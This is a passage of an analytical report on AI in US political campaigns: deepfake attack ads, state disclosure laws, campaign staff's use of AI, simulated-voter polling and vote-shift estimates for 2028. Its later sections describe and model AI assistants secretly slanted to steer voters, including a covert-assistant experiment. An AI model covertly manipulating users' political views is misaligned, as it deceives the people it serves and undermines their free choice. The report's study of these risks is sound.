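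A smaller Dutch experiment did find some damage to a politician. Tom Dobber and colleagues (2021) made a deepfake in which a Christian Democratic leader joked about Christ's crucifixion, and showed it to some of their 278 participants. Viewers had a lower opinion of him than people who hadn't seen it, but their opinion of his party, which is closer to what decides a vote, didn't fall. The sample was small, so the estimates are imprecise, and participants answered right after watching. The experiment also compared the deepfake with no attack at all, so it can't show that the deepfake worked better than a printed accusation would have.

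Democrats bet that deepfakes would hurt the people who made them. Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner (2007) pooled 111 studies of negative campaigning and found no good evidence that it wins votes, partly because voters think less of the attacker. In 2024, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University similarly found that viewers who saw an AI label on a political advertisement gave lower ratings to the candidate who had run it. The effect was clearest for attack advertisements.

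A larger experiment suggests the opposite. Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke (2024) described various uses of AI in campaigns to more than 7,600 Americans. People disliked the deceptive uses most. Reading about them increased support for banning AI but didn't significantly lower people's opinion of the party responsible, even when it was the opposing party.

The two results are consistent if viewers most readily penalize someone they don't know. A little-known candidate in a primary, where supporters have an acceptable alternative, would then risk more from a deepfake than Paxton did in a general election. In that case, the 95% who call such videos unacceptable would also be a poor guide to how many would change their vote over one.

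None of these experiments measured how real commercials affected votes. A campaign could do so at modest cost by randomly choosing which media markets get an advertisement. Governor Rick Perry's Texas campaign set a precedent in 2006, when it let political scientists randomise about $2 million of early television and radio advertising. Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw found that the television advertisements moved support strongly in the week they ran, but that the effect had largely gone a week or two later. If the effects of the 2026 deepfakes faded as quickly, the ones from the spring did little or nothing for Paxton in November.

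### The rules on AI in political advertisements

The United States has no federal law on AI in political advertisements. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the Federal Election Commission to write a rule, but the commission declined in September 2024. It said that an existing ban on campaigns fraudulently posing as speaking for an opponent applies whatever the technology. That ban may not cover a deepfake that carries its real sponsor's name. The same year, the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to announce when a political advertisement contains AI-made content, but it never adopted the rule.

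An older law bars broadcasters from censoring a legally qualified candidate's advertisements, so a station that spots a deepfake in one can't cut it out. But stations may refuse advertisements from outside groups. In a race like the one in Texas, where outside groups did most of the spending, stations had some power over most of the commercials but almost none over the candidates' own.

The states have filled part of the gap. Ilana Beller, who leads Public Citizen's work on state AI laws, counted 28 states with laws on AI in political advertisements in the spring of 2026. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 29, and by October Greenwood put the number with a disclosure requirement at 30. Most of these laws require a label rather than banning the content. Many apply only to campaigns, so in those states a private person can legally repost a deepfake without its label.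 Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame this patchwork for the many advertisements with no disclosure.

Texas has one of the oldest and strictest laws on political deepfakes. Since 2019 it has been a crime there to make a deepfake video with intent to deceive, in order to injure a candidate or influence an election, and to distribute it within 30 days of the vote. The Senate committee and Citizens for Sanity released their attack videos months before that period began. The intent requirement would also protect an obvious joke, such as the singing Talarico, even within the 30 days.

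Stricter laws have run into the constitutional protection of free speech. In 2024 California banned the knowing distribution of deceptive AI-made election content in the 120 days before a vote, and in a separate law required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made the parody advertisement with a fake Kamala Harris voice that Elon Musk reposted that summer, sued. Judge John Mendez suspended most of the ban in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". California had allowed parody only with a label, which at the required size would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws, finding that the ban violated the First Amendment and that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

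Minnesota's law, which makes some election deepfakes a crime, has held up better in court so far, though mostly on procedural grounds. Kohls and a Republican state legislator asked a federal court to suspend it. The court refused in January 2025 because the legislator had waited too long to sue and Kohls, who marked his videos as parody, was at little risk of prosecution. X, Musk's social media company, sued to challenge the law in April 2025.

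The California decisions leave more room for a modest label than for a ban, and most states have taken roughly that approach. A label protects voters only if they notice it and change their judgement because of it. Brennen and colleagues tested the wording required in Michigan and Florida and found that many viewers didn't notice it. Those who do may not discount what they have seen. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University who studies political deepfakes, told reporters in May that disclaimers don't seem to stop false advertisements from persuading people.

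Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested whether warnings stop deepfakes from influencing viewers, using fake videos of people confessing to crimes or other misconduct. Participants warned that a video was fake still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including many who said they believed the warning. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with text. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, and told some that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The message moved opinion by nearly ten points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed them.

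These results seem to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's finding that a short notice nearly halved a chatbot's effect. But that notice warned of manipulation, while an AI label on a commercial only discloses how the pictures were made, and viewers already know that a political advertisement is trying to persuade them. A label stating that the candidate never spoke the words, as Michigan's does, gives viewers information they can use if they read it.

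Labels and warnings can also make people doubt accurate content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) labelled news headlines "AI-generated" and found that nearly 5,000 American and British participants rated them less accurate, whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. In an earlier pair of experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow gave people general warnings about political deepfakes. The warnings didn't help people spot fakes, and they made people doubt real videos of politicians.

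## Who runs campaigns now, and what would count as AI running an election

AI made the pictures in the deepfakes of James Talarico, but people decided to attack him, chose the words and paid for the airtime. How much of a campaign AI runs depends on who makes such decisions in each campaign job, from writing messages to signing the accounts.

### How much campaign staff use AI

Most American campaign professionals now use AI every day, mainly for office work. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), found that 57% reported using AI daily, up from 34% a year earlier. Asked how it had helped them most, 38% chose drafting proposals and internal documents, 37% summarising large amounts of text, and 34% brainstorming.

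Generating creative content for voters, such as videos and graphics, ranked much lower. Only 15% of respondents named it as one of the most valuable uses of AI in AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025), and the 2026 share was about the same. In June 2026, FiftyPlusOne mistakenly presented the 15% figure as that year's.

The 15% may leave out some consultants who make AI content, since someone who produces an AI video every week but saves more time on proposals might not have picked it. Four newsletter authors and consultants surveyed 68 campaign professionals in May 2026, and 53% said they used AI to generate ad creative (Greenwood, 2026, *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*). That sample is small, and people who answer a newsletter author's survey about AI are probably keener on it than most campaign workers.

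In the same survey, 63% of campaign strategists use AI daily and another 24% use it several times a week, according to Anchor Change, the newsletter of Katie Harbath, one of the survey's organisers. The widely repeated claim that 87% use it daily, which appears in The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, combines the two groups.

Few consultants had given AI the power to act. In the AAPC's March survey, 13% actively used agents, which are AI tools that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, and about a quarter had experimented with them. Unlike a chatbot that only drafts a memo for a person, an agent can also send it.

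### What AI did in each job

Candidates still appeared in public and answered for their decisions themselves. The closest case to an AI stand-in came in October 2024, when two long-shot challengers to Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, debated an AI avatar of him after he declined to take part. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) recounts the episode. One of the challengers had built the avatar, so it served that challenger's campaign rather than Beyer's.

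In strategy, AI mostly supplied material for people to judge. American Bridge, a Democratic opposition research group, used it to vet about 250 Republican candidates, and Swing Left, which canvasses for Democrats, used it to summarise hundreds of doorstep conversations at a time. In *Can AI Actually Make Strategic Decisions for Your Campaign Right Now?*, a 2025 article in Campaigns & Elections, the consultant Caitlin Huxley went further and asked a chatbot for ten ways to reach voters in apartment blocks. It suggested asking property managers for access, which she thought they would refuse, and putting up signs, though the residents have no yards. After she criticised each idea, it suggested personalised video texts inviting people to small local events, which she thought worth trying. She concluded that AI "certainly cannot run your campaign".

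Her claim that AI could not process anything as large as a voter file is already out of date. By June 2026, a congressional campaign in California had connected its database to Claude so that any staff member could ask it questions in plain language. Her other point has held up better, because the chatbot had no information about what she had already tried in those buildings until she provided it, and a more capable model would have had the same problem unless somebody had written that history down.

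There is little sign of AI setting campaign budgets, but software has made some spending choices for years. When a campaign buys advertisements on Facebook, people set the total budget and the audience, and the platform's system picks which users in that audience see them. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues (2021) bought political advertisements to test this system. Facebook delivered them more often to users who already leaned the advertiser's way and charged more to reach the others, even when the advertisements were targeted at both groups.

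AI probably does a larger share of the writing than of any other campaign job. In the May survey, 59% of respondents used it to draft copy. Of those who used AI for material that voters see, only 12% always disclosed it. Republican strategist Eric Wilson told The New York Times that because voters dislike AI, "you're just not going to see people bragging about it".

People who make advertisements with AI still make many of the choices. *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (Greenwood, 2026) describes an AI-assisted creative process that is labour-intensive, "achingly so". *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* (Caldwell, 2026) describes an Illinois primary advertisement in which Bobby Rush, a former congressman whose voice had been damaged by throat cancer, endorsed Jesse Jackson Jr., who went on to lose. Rush began in his own voice, said he had asked the producers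 to use AI, and continued in a restored voice. A voice actor could not have done this as honestly, and the decision to use AI was Rush's.

Fundraisers use AI to write appeals and find donors. The National Republican Senatorial Committee uses it to identify new small donors, according to Axios. In the AAPC's surveys, though, the share of respondents who counted writing emails, texts and fundraising copy among AI's most valuable uses fell from 26% to 20% in a year. Sampling error could explain the drop.

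Software came closest to acting alone in voter contact. In the Wisconsin race, AI texting agents wrote their own replies, although staff chose the recipients and the source material. Only 18% of respondents in the May survey used chatbots or automated replies. More often, AI supported a human canvasser. In one workflow Harbath describes, a canvasser dictates notes after each visit. An agent transcribes them, labels them by issue and writes the voter a message in the candidate's voice, ready to send from the texting tool.

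In legal compliance, people have deliberately kept the final decision. In April, NGP VAN (2026), the main technology supplier to Democratic campaigns, released a tool that flags possible errors in campaign finance reports before a committee files them. The tool can't change a filing. Regulators in Montana and Hawaii also use AI to flag suspect reports, but officials decide whether there was a violation, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

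### Republican and Democratic practice

Republican consultants use AI more than Democratic ones. In the AAPC's 2026 survey, 64% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats used it daily, both up about 20 points in a year.

The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official told Axios that Gemini fits the committee's existing tools, and that staff use of AI had risen under the policy. The rule restricts the choice of product more than the use of AI, and it covers only the committee. In the May survey, 82% of Democrats said they used Claude.

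Other Democratic organisations face resistance to AI. Progressive groups told The New York Times that they get angry emails about it, and unionised staff worry about their jobs. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) argues that Democrats will lose elections because of this hesitation, since campaigns that use AI get more done with each staff member. Higher Ground invests in AI tools for Democratic campaigns, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the California campaigns it describes did get a lot done with few people. One congressional campaign knocked on 500,000 doors and placed 1.5 million calls using a platform built by a two-person engineering team, at about a quarter of the usual cost per call.

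Neither party's clients are pushing consultants hard to use AI. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Use Among Political Consultants is Booming. Here’s How* (2026) reports that only 8% of consultants said most of their clients actively wanted them to use AI.

### Simulated voters as a substitute for polls

AI replaces people most directly in polling, where language models answer questions in place of voters. To run a simulated poll, a company gives a model a profile, such as a 52-year-old nurse in suburban Georgia who voted for Trump in 2020, and has it answer as that person would. The company repeats this for thousands of profiles that together resemble the electorate and adds up the answers. Republican strategists told Axios that they use Aaru, which works along these lines, because it is much faster and cheaper than polling real voters. They also load polls and news stories into MiroFish to forecast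 how voters would react to an event such as the end of the Iran war.

In one encouraging early test, *Out of One, Many*, Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the profiles of real respondents to a long-running American election survey, and its predicted votes closely matched the respondents' own. But the profiles included party, and more than nine in ten Republicans and Democrats vote for their party's presidential candidate. A model that had learned only that fact would score well, but campaigns already know it. They pay pollsters to find out how independents and wavering voters will vote, and who will turn out.

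Simulations do worse there. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate social and political groups as if it were different survey respondents. Its averages came close to the real ones, but its answers varied too little from person to person, and the same prompt gave different results three months apart. Leah von der Heyde and colleagues had GPT-3.5 predict votes in Germany's 2017 election. It overstated support for the Greens and the Left and predicted the votes of typical voters best. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

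Even a better model can't reflect a shift in opinion from last week that nobody has written about or polled yet. Adding fresh polls, as MiroFish's users do, helps, but then the simulation depends on the polls it was meant to replace. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) got strong results by instead giving the model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The simulated people matched the real ones' survey answers 85% as well as the real ones matched their own answers two weeks later. But a two-hour interview costs far more than a poll response.

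Simulations may be more useful for comparing messages. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85, out of a maximum of 1, but tended to be too large. A campaign could use such predictions to drop its weakest ideas cheaply. It would gain fewer votes from ranking finished television advertisements, because Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that these differ little in effect.

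The companies' record is limited. Semafor reported in 2024 that Aaru's simulation of a New York Democratic primary had come within 371 votes of the result, but one accurate forecast could be luck. The strategists told Axios that Aaru models an area's voters well, but the article gives no forecasts to check against results. To show that simulated voters can replace polls, a company would have to publish forecasts for many races in advance and beat both the polls and a simple guess based on each district's past votes.

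### What the law reserves for people

AI cannot legally hold federal office because software has no citizenship. The Constitution requires a member of the House to be at least 25 and to have been a citizen for seven years, a senator to be at least 30 and to have been a citizen for nine, and a president to be at least 35, a natural-born citizen and a US resident for 14 years. State laws generally require candidates for lower offices to be eligible voters, which also excludes AI.

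Campaigns also need a person to oversee their money. Every federal political committee must have a treasurer, and it can't raise or spend anything while the post is vacant. The treasurer, or an agent the treasurer designates, must authorise every payment. The treasurer also signs the committee's reports and is personally responsible for their accuracy and for filing them on time. A treasurer could let software prepare every payment and sign whatever it produced, but would still be responsible for any mistakes.

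Federal candidates must also state in their television and radio advertisements that they approved the message. Outside groups, which did most of the spending in the Texas Senate race, have no candidate to make that statement.

### AI on the ballot

In 2024, two men tried to get around the eligibility rules by running for office themselves and promising to follow an AI's decisions. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, with a chatbot he called VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen. He had built it with OpenAI's technology and said it would make the decisions while he attended the meetings and signed the papers. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a real person who can vote may run for office. Miller met that requirement and stayed on the ballot. OpenAI shut down the original chatbot because the company's rules didn't allow campaigning. Miller lost the August primary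 with 327 votes, about 3%.

In Britain's general election that July, the businessman Steve Endacott ran in the Brighton Pavilion constituency as "AI Steve". Voters could talk to an AI version of him at any hour, and he proposed that local volunteers score the policies that came out of those conversations. Endacott himself would have sat in Parliament and voted as they directed. He won 179 votes, or 0.3%, and came last.

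These results are weak evidence of whether AI can campaign well, because both men were unknown independents, who usually lose badly. They do show that the novelty attracted very few votes. Neither man would have been legally bound to follow the software after winning, so voters would have had to trust him to keep his promise, as with any other candidate.

Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded by an artist collective in 2022, went further by using an AI model to generate its policy goals (Schneier on Security, *AI and the Future of American Politics*, 2025). In 2025 Denmark hosted a "summit" of eight such AI political agents. The same article calls the party more an art project than a popular movement.

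### AI in checking and counting votes

Running a campaign is different from running the vote, and an AI that decided which ballots counted could change a result without persuading anyone. *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Fulcrum, states that AI is not yet counting votes. The scanners that read most American ballots follow fixed rules, and nearly all voters mark or check a paper record that officials can recount by hand.

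AI has come closer to being used in the steps before votes are counted. In 2024, ten North Carolina counties tested automated software that compared the signatures on postal ballots with those on file. The software failed to match about 11% of the ballot signatures. People reviewed those signatures and approved most of them. Technical faults also complicated the test. The pilot didn't affect whether any ballot counted.

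If software like that had the final say, an 11% failure rate would put about 11,000 of every 100,000 postal ballots in doubt, most of them apparently valid. North Carolina elected a state Supreme Court justice that same year by 734 votes. If the failures fell more heavily on one party's voters, for instance because older people's signatures change more, the software could have decided that race. This danger doesn't depend on how persuasive AI is, and officials can remove it by having a person decide every rejection.

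### Five things "running an election" could mean

People who say that AI will run elections can mean at least five things, each of which would need different evidence.

The weakest test is whether AI makes most of the campaign content that voters read, hear and watch. Content should be weighted by how many people see it, since software can produce huge numbers of emails that few people open. Commercials were far from meeting this test in 2026, when known AI-made ones accounted for 1.6% of political advertising spending. Emails, scripts and social media posts may already be close, given that 59% of the professionals in the May survey drafted copy with AI. Nobody has measured how much of the final wording came from a model, which would require access to campaigns' drafts.

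AI running an election could also mean that AI holds most conversations with voters. For campaigns' own outreach, that would require software to handle the campaign's side of more than half of two-way exchanges. The Wisconsin programme held 21,316 conversations by its organisers' count, which is small beside the outreach of the California congressional campaign with the two engineers. If only 5% of that campaign's knocks and calls led to a conversation, it held 100,000. Conversations with general assistants such as ChatGPT are separate, because voters start them and no campaign controls them. Polling presented at Higher Ground's debrief found that 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Even with that use, most political talk is still among family, friends and colleagues.

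A much stronger claim is that AI sets a campaign's strategy and spending without human approval. The evidence would be records showing that software chose the targets, message and budget, then carried out the plan with nobody approving it. No campaign is known to have worked this way in 2026, and the treasurer rules forbid unapproved spending. But tools for attempting it are arriving. In August, NGP VAN announced a way to connect AI agents directly to Democratic campaigns' voter and donor data, though only for selected testers.

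Sign-off can also become a formality, and the paperwork would not show it. A better test is how often staff reject or change what the software recommends, and whether they can explain the plan without it. If they approve 99 of every 100 recommendations without reading them, the software sets the strategy, whatever the law requires. Many campaigns would struggle to answer these questions. A third of the professionals in the May survey said their organisation had no AI policy, so it had no written rule on who must approve what.

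The claim that computing power decides elections is the easiest to test with statistics. Across a few hundred races, a researcher would record each side's spending on AI, its total budget and the district's past votes, then check which best predicted the winner. Past votes alone identify the winner in most House districts. To support the claim, AI spending would have to predict winners better than past votes do, including in the few dozen close seats where past votes are little help. The researcher would also need to compare campaigns with similar budgets, because rich ones can buy more of everything.

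Nobody has the data to do this, since campaigns don't report computing costs separately. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Republicans used AI more but Democrats won control of Congress. AI may still have helped Republicans, but not enough to outweigh the national mood. Chow also found that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. That money was meant to elect friendly politicians, so the groups' poor results aren't evidence of how well AI works as a campaign tool.

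Finally, AI could be the candidate or control the vote count. These are yes-or-no questions of law about whether an election authority has accepted software as a candidate and whether software's decision on a ballot is final, with no person able to overturn it. In 2026 the answer to both was no.

### Which meaning fits which prediction

| Prediction | What would have to be true | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
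| Harris and Raskin: the side with "greater compute power" wins | Computing power predicts winners better than money or partisanship | No evidence for it, some against |
| Harari: AI plays "a bigger role than humans" in 2028 | AI makes most content, holds most conversations or sets strategy, depending on what "role" means | Possibly true of written content, not of the others |
| Fung and Lessig: Clogger wins the presidency for its client | AI sets strategy without real sign-off, and the better machine wins | Neither |
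| Commentators: the "first AI election" | AI makes a noticeable amount of content | True, as it was to a lesser degree in 2024 |

None of these predictions requires AI to run for office or count the votes. Harari's is the most likely to come true in 2028, because on its loosest reading AI would only have to draft most campaign emails. His argument about manufactured intimacy requires much more, since software would have to hold long-running conversations with a large share of voters.

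The amount of content AI produces is poor evidence that it controls a campaign, because the people who request the content can decide its purpose and whether to use it. If a campaign has AI write 500 versions of a letter and then picks the best one to mail, the campaign still made the decision. Some AI content also comes from outside the campaign. Fans created many of the AI videos that made Spencer Pratt prominent in the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, and he shared some of them.

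Campaign staff have less control when there are too many conversations to check. Reading all 21,316 Wisconsin conversations at two minutes each would take one person about 710 hours, or 18 working weeks, and the race was over within two months of the idea. Staff could realistically look only at the replies the software flagged. At ten million conversations, which a presidential campaign might attempt, they could read only a tiny sample. They would still choose the candidate's positions and the list of voters, but the software would determine what the campaign told each voter.

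## How many votes AI could move in 2028, and how it could be measured

A presidential campaign that held ten million AI conversations would operate at about 470 times the scale of the Wisconsin texting programme. Nobody has measured how many votes that would move, but the cases so far provide most of the numbers needed to estimate it.

| Case | People reached | Take-up | Immediate effect per person | What remained later | Real votes measured? |
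|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Šimečka audio, Slovakia, 2023 | 143,000 recorded views | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Fake Biden calls, New Hampshire, 2024 | At least 9,581 calls | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Fake Connolly video, Ireland, 2025 | Tens of thousands of views | Unknown | None visible in the result | Unknown | No |
| Candidate chatbots, US, 2024 | 2,306 | Paid to take part | 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump | About a third after six weeks | No, stated votes |
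| Candidate chatbots, Canada and Poland, 2025 | 3,648 | Paid to take part | About 10 points among the other side's voters | Not measured | No, stated votes |
| Policy chatbots, Britain | 76,977 | Paid to take part | 8 to 11 points on a 100-point scale | About 40% after a month | No, opinions |
| Covert assistant, US, 2026 | 1,422 | 60% saw a mention | 1 point on a policy question | Not measured | No, opinions |
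| AI texting, Wisconsin, 2026 | 1.17 million | 0.9% to 1.8% | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| AI-made advertisements, US, 2026 | Unknown ($187 million spent) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Most of the experiments paid people to take part, so they measure persuasion well but barely measure take-up, the share of people who would engage without being paid. The fakes, texts and advertisements reached voters in real campaigns, but had no comparison group. Only Velez and colleagues measured both persuasion and take-up, using a covert assistant they built, and it argued about a policy rather than a candidate. An estimate for 2028 therefore has to combine a persuasion rate from paid participants with a take-up rate from strangers who got a text.

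### How close the deciding states were

A candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win. Kamala Harris got 226 in 2024, and winning Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania would have brought her to exactly 270. Trump won those states by a combined 229,766 votes, according to the election analyst Dave Wasserman, quoted in The Nation (2024). The 2020 election was closer. Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined 42,918 votes. If he had lost them, the Electoral College would have tied at 269–269, leaving the House of Representatives to choose the president.

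Mackerras, an Australian election analyst, lists Biden's 2020 margins. The American Presidency Project, an archive at UC Santa Barbara, has the certified 2024 vote totals for Wisconsin and Michigan.

| State | Margin in votes | Margin in points | Switchers needed | Conversations needed | Share of other voters who would have to talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2020 | 11,779 | 0.24 | 5,890 | 141,000 | 6% |
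| Arizona, 2020 | 10,457 | 0.31 | 5,229 | 125,000 | 7% |
| Wisconsin, 2020 | 20,682 | 0.63 | 10,342 | 248,000 | 15% |
| Wisconsin, 2024 | 29,397 | 0.86 | 14,699 | 353,000 | 20% |
| Michigan, 2024 | 80,103 | 1.41 | 40,052 | 961,000 | 33% |
| Pennsylvania, 2024 | 120,266 | 1.71 | 60,134 | 1,443,000 | 40% |

A switcher is someone who leaves the winner for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. The number of conversations is 24 times the number of switchers, because the pro-Harris chatbot won over one in 24 people who weren't already planning to vote for her. The last column is the number of conversations divided by the number of people who voted for anyone other than the runner-up. Trump was the runner-up in 2020, and the pro-Trump chatbot won over only one in 43, so his campaign would have needed nearly twice as many conversations as the 2020 rows show.

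When analysts rank the states from the winner's largest margin to the smallest, the tipping-point state is the one that takes the winner past 270 electoral votes. In 2024 it was Pennsylvania. Good Morning America (2024) reported that the tipping-point state had a smaller margin than Pennsylvania's in only six of the 20 presidential elections since the Second World War.

### What a texting programme would have needed in Wisconsin

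To win Wisconsin for Harris in 2024, a programme would have had to switch 14,699 Trump voters. If one in 24 conversations switched a voter, that would have taken about 353,000 conversations. In the state's 2026 Supreme Court race, 1.8% of the people texted had a conversation. At that rate, the programme would have had to text more than 19 million people, in a state with about 4.7 million eligible voters. Harris would also have needed Michigan and Pennsylvania to win the presidency.

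Money and volume are not the obstacle. At the Wisconsin programme's seven cents per person, 19 million texts would cost about $1.4 million, a small sum in a presidential race. Urban Milwaukee's *State Voters Slammed with Mostly Republican Political Texts* reports an estimate from RoboKiller, which sells a spam-blocking app, that Wisconsin residents got 46 million political texts in 30 days of autumn 2020, or about ten for every eligible voter.

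The campaign would instead run out of new people to persuade. Texting everyone four times wouldn't produce four times as many switchers, because many of those who answer the second message will have already answered the first.

### Changing one number at a time

A more realistic starting point is one round of texts to the 1.75 million people in Wisconsin who voted for someone other than Harris in 2024. This is still generous, because it assumes that the campaign knows who they are, every vote it gains comes from Trump, the effect doesn't fade before election day, and the other side does nothing.

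| Assumption changed | Effect on the margin, in votes | Share of the 29,397 needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (1.8% take-up, one switch in 24) | 2,600 | 9% |
| Take-up of 10% | 14,600 | 50% |
| Take-up of just over 20% | 29,400 | 100% |
| One switch in ten, as in Canada and Poland | 6,300 | 21% |
| Only a third of the effect lasts | 900 | 3% |
| The opponent gains half as many votes the same way | 1,300 | 4% |

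Take-up is the only one of these that could plausibly flip the state by itself. If it stayed at 1.8%, the chatbot would have to win over nearly half the people it talked to, and no experiment with a presidential candidate has come close. Take-up of 10% combined with the Canadian and Polish persuasion rate would also be enough, moving the margin by 35,000 votes.

The 10% figure is the top of the response range that Marty Santalucia of Vector Political gave NPR, but his totals work out to about 1%. The required take-up is probably higher than 20%, because fewer than half of the votes that Harris's chatbot gained in the experiment came from Trump. Each gain therefore moved the margin by about 1.4 votes instead of two, which raises the required take-up to about 28%.

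Phone calls might get more people to talk, but we have no reliable figure for how many would talk to an AI caller, and American rules require consent before a call with an AI voice. An AI would probably also persuade less by phone, because speech limits how quickly and how much it can say. In typed conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI held to human speed and length moved people about 30% less than an unrestricted one. If speech reduced the effect by the same amount, the campaign would need conversations with about 29% of the 1.75 million, before the correction for where the votes come from.

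Some voters already use chatbots, so no one has to persuade them to start a conversation. In polling presented at Higher Ground Labs' debrief, 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Suppose 15% of the 1.75 million did so, and all used one assistant whose maker had secretly instructed it to argue for Harris. If one in 24 of them switched, the margin would move by about 22,000 votes, three-quarters of what she needed. But a hidden slant probably persuades less than an open argument. In the summer 2026 experiments, which covered a different subject, it had about half the effect, which would reduce the shift to about 11,000 votes. The 15% would also split their questions among several companies' chatbots.

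A company could instead slip arguments into everyday conversations, as the covert assistant did. The experiment's best estimate, scaled down to a presidential race, is a shift of 0.1 points, or about 3,400 switchers in Wisconsin if every voter there used the assistant. The top of the experiment's range, scaled the same way, is about 12,700 switchers, which would nearly have reversed the state's result. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a decisive effect from a company whose customers include every voter, but no such company exists.

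Campaigns can limit how much persuasion fades by waiting until the last week, but by then many people will have voted early or by post, and the campaign will have fewer days to get replies.

### A margin of a few hundred votes

Al Gore would have become president if 269 Bush voters in Florida had switched to him in 2000. If one in 24 conversations switched a vote, a campaign would need about 6,500 conversations to switch that many. It could get them by texting 360,000 people, for about $26,000. If only a third of the effect lasted, it would have to text 1.1 million people, slightly fewer than the Wisconsin programme did.

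Almost anything can decide an election with a margin that small. Jonathan Wand and colleagues (2001) estimated that a confusing ballot in Palm Beach County caused more than 2,000 Democratic voters to vote for Pat Buchanan by mistake, several times Bush's margin in Florida. If Florida voters had also received AI texts, the texts might have decided the election in the same sense as the ballot did, and nobody could have proved it from the result.

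Margins like this are rare. PBS's *The size of Donald Trump's 2024 election victory, explained in 5 charts* (2024) reports that Trump's margins in the seven battleground states total about 760,000 votes, compared with about 46,000 for the closest states in 2000. The starting estimate of 2,600 votes is 0.08% of the votes cast in Wisconsin, and only one of the 20 elections from 1948 to 2024 had a tipping-point state with a smaller margin. With 10% take-up, the effect would be 0.43%, just below the 0.44% margin in the tipping-point state of 1948.

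That suggests about a 5% chance that the margin will be smaller than the effect of an unopposed programme. The programme would also have to help the candidate who would otherwise lose, which halves the chance to 2–3%. One election is little evidence for estimating a probability, but it is enough to show that the closeness of the race matters more than any likely improvement in the chatbot.

AI is more likely to change the result of a primary. Rick Santorum won the 2012 Iowa Republican caucuses by 34 votes, so the result would have changed if 18 of his voters had switched to the runner-up, which would have taken about 430 conversations at the same rate. Both parties may have crowded primaries in 2028, and voters can't use party to choose between the candidates.

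### What could make the effect larger in 2028

Models will be better by 2028. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested the two models behind their assistant in single open conversations about basic income. DeepSeek V3.2 moved people by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82, but the samples were small enough that chance could explain the difference. If a gain of that size were real and carried over to candidates, one switch in 24 would become about one in 16, and the take-up needed in Wisconsin would fall from 20% to 14%. A take-up of 14% is still about eight times what the texts achieved.

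The candidates may also be less familiar to voters. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so 2028 will be the first presidential election since 2012 without him on the ballot. If the pro-Harris chatbot was more persuasive than the pro-Trump one because Harris was a newer nominee, the American figures could be too low for a race between two newer nominees. By November, though, voters will know both much better than Canadians knew Mark Carney.

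Campaigns will have more data. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reported that the data AI companies gathered in 2026 will help aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. AI texting also provides data on what each voter asks about. Working America's targeting brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state, and a similar gain would raise the chatbot's rate from about four votes per 100 to nearly ten.

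The Wisconsin programme would then need only 150,000 conversations. But good targeting leaves out people who won't be persuaded. If a quarter of the 1.75 million were persuadable, more than a third of that group would have to take part. Better data would therefore make a programme cheaper but wouldn't solve the problem of low take-up.

One side might also use AI much more than the other, so less of the effect would cancel out. Republican groups ran 90% of the AI-made advertisements that Deck reported on. Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that AI's environmental footprint and effect on unions are much more awkward for Democrats than for Republicans. This gap may not last two years, since either party can buy the same tools. It also isn't uniform, as the best-documented programme so far, Wisconsin's AI texts, was for the candidate Democrats supported.

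Cheaper video probably matters least in a presidential race, where campaigns could always afford to film. AI may also help them respond to news faster. Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Public Radio that before AI it was very hard to spread misinformation at scale "in a way that almost responds in real time to events".

### What could keep it small

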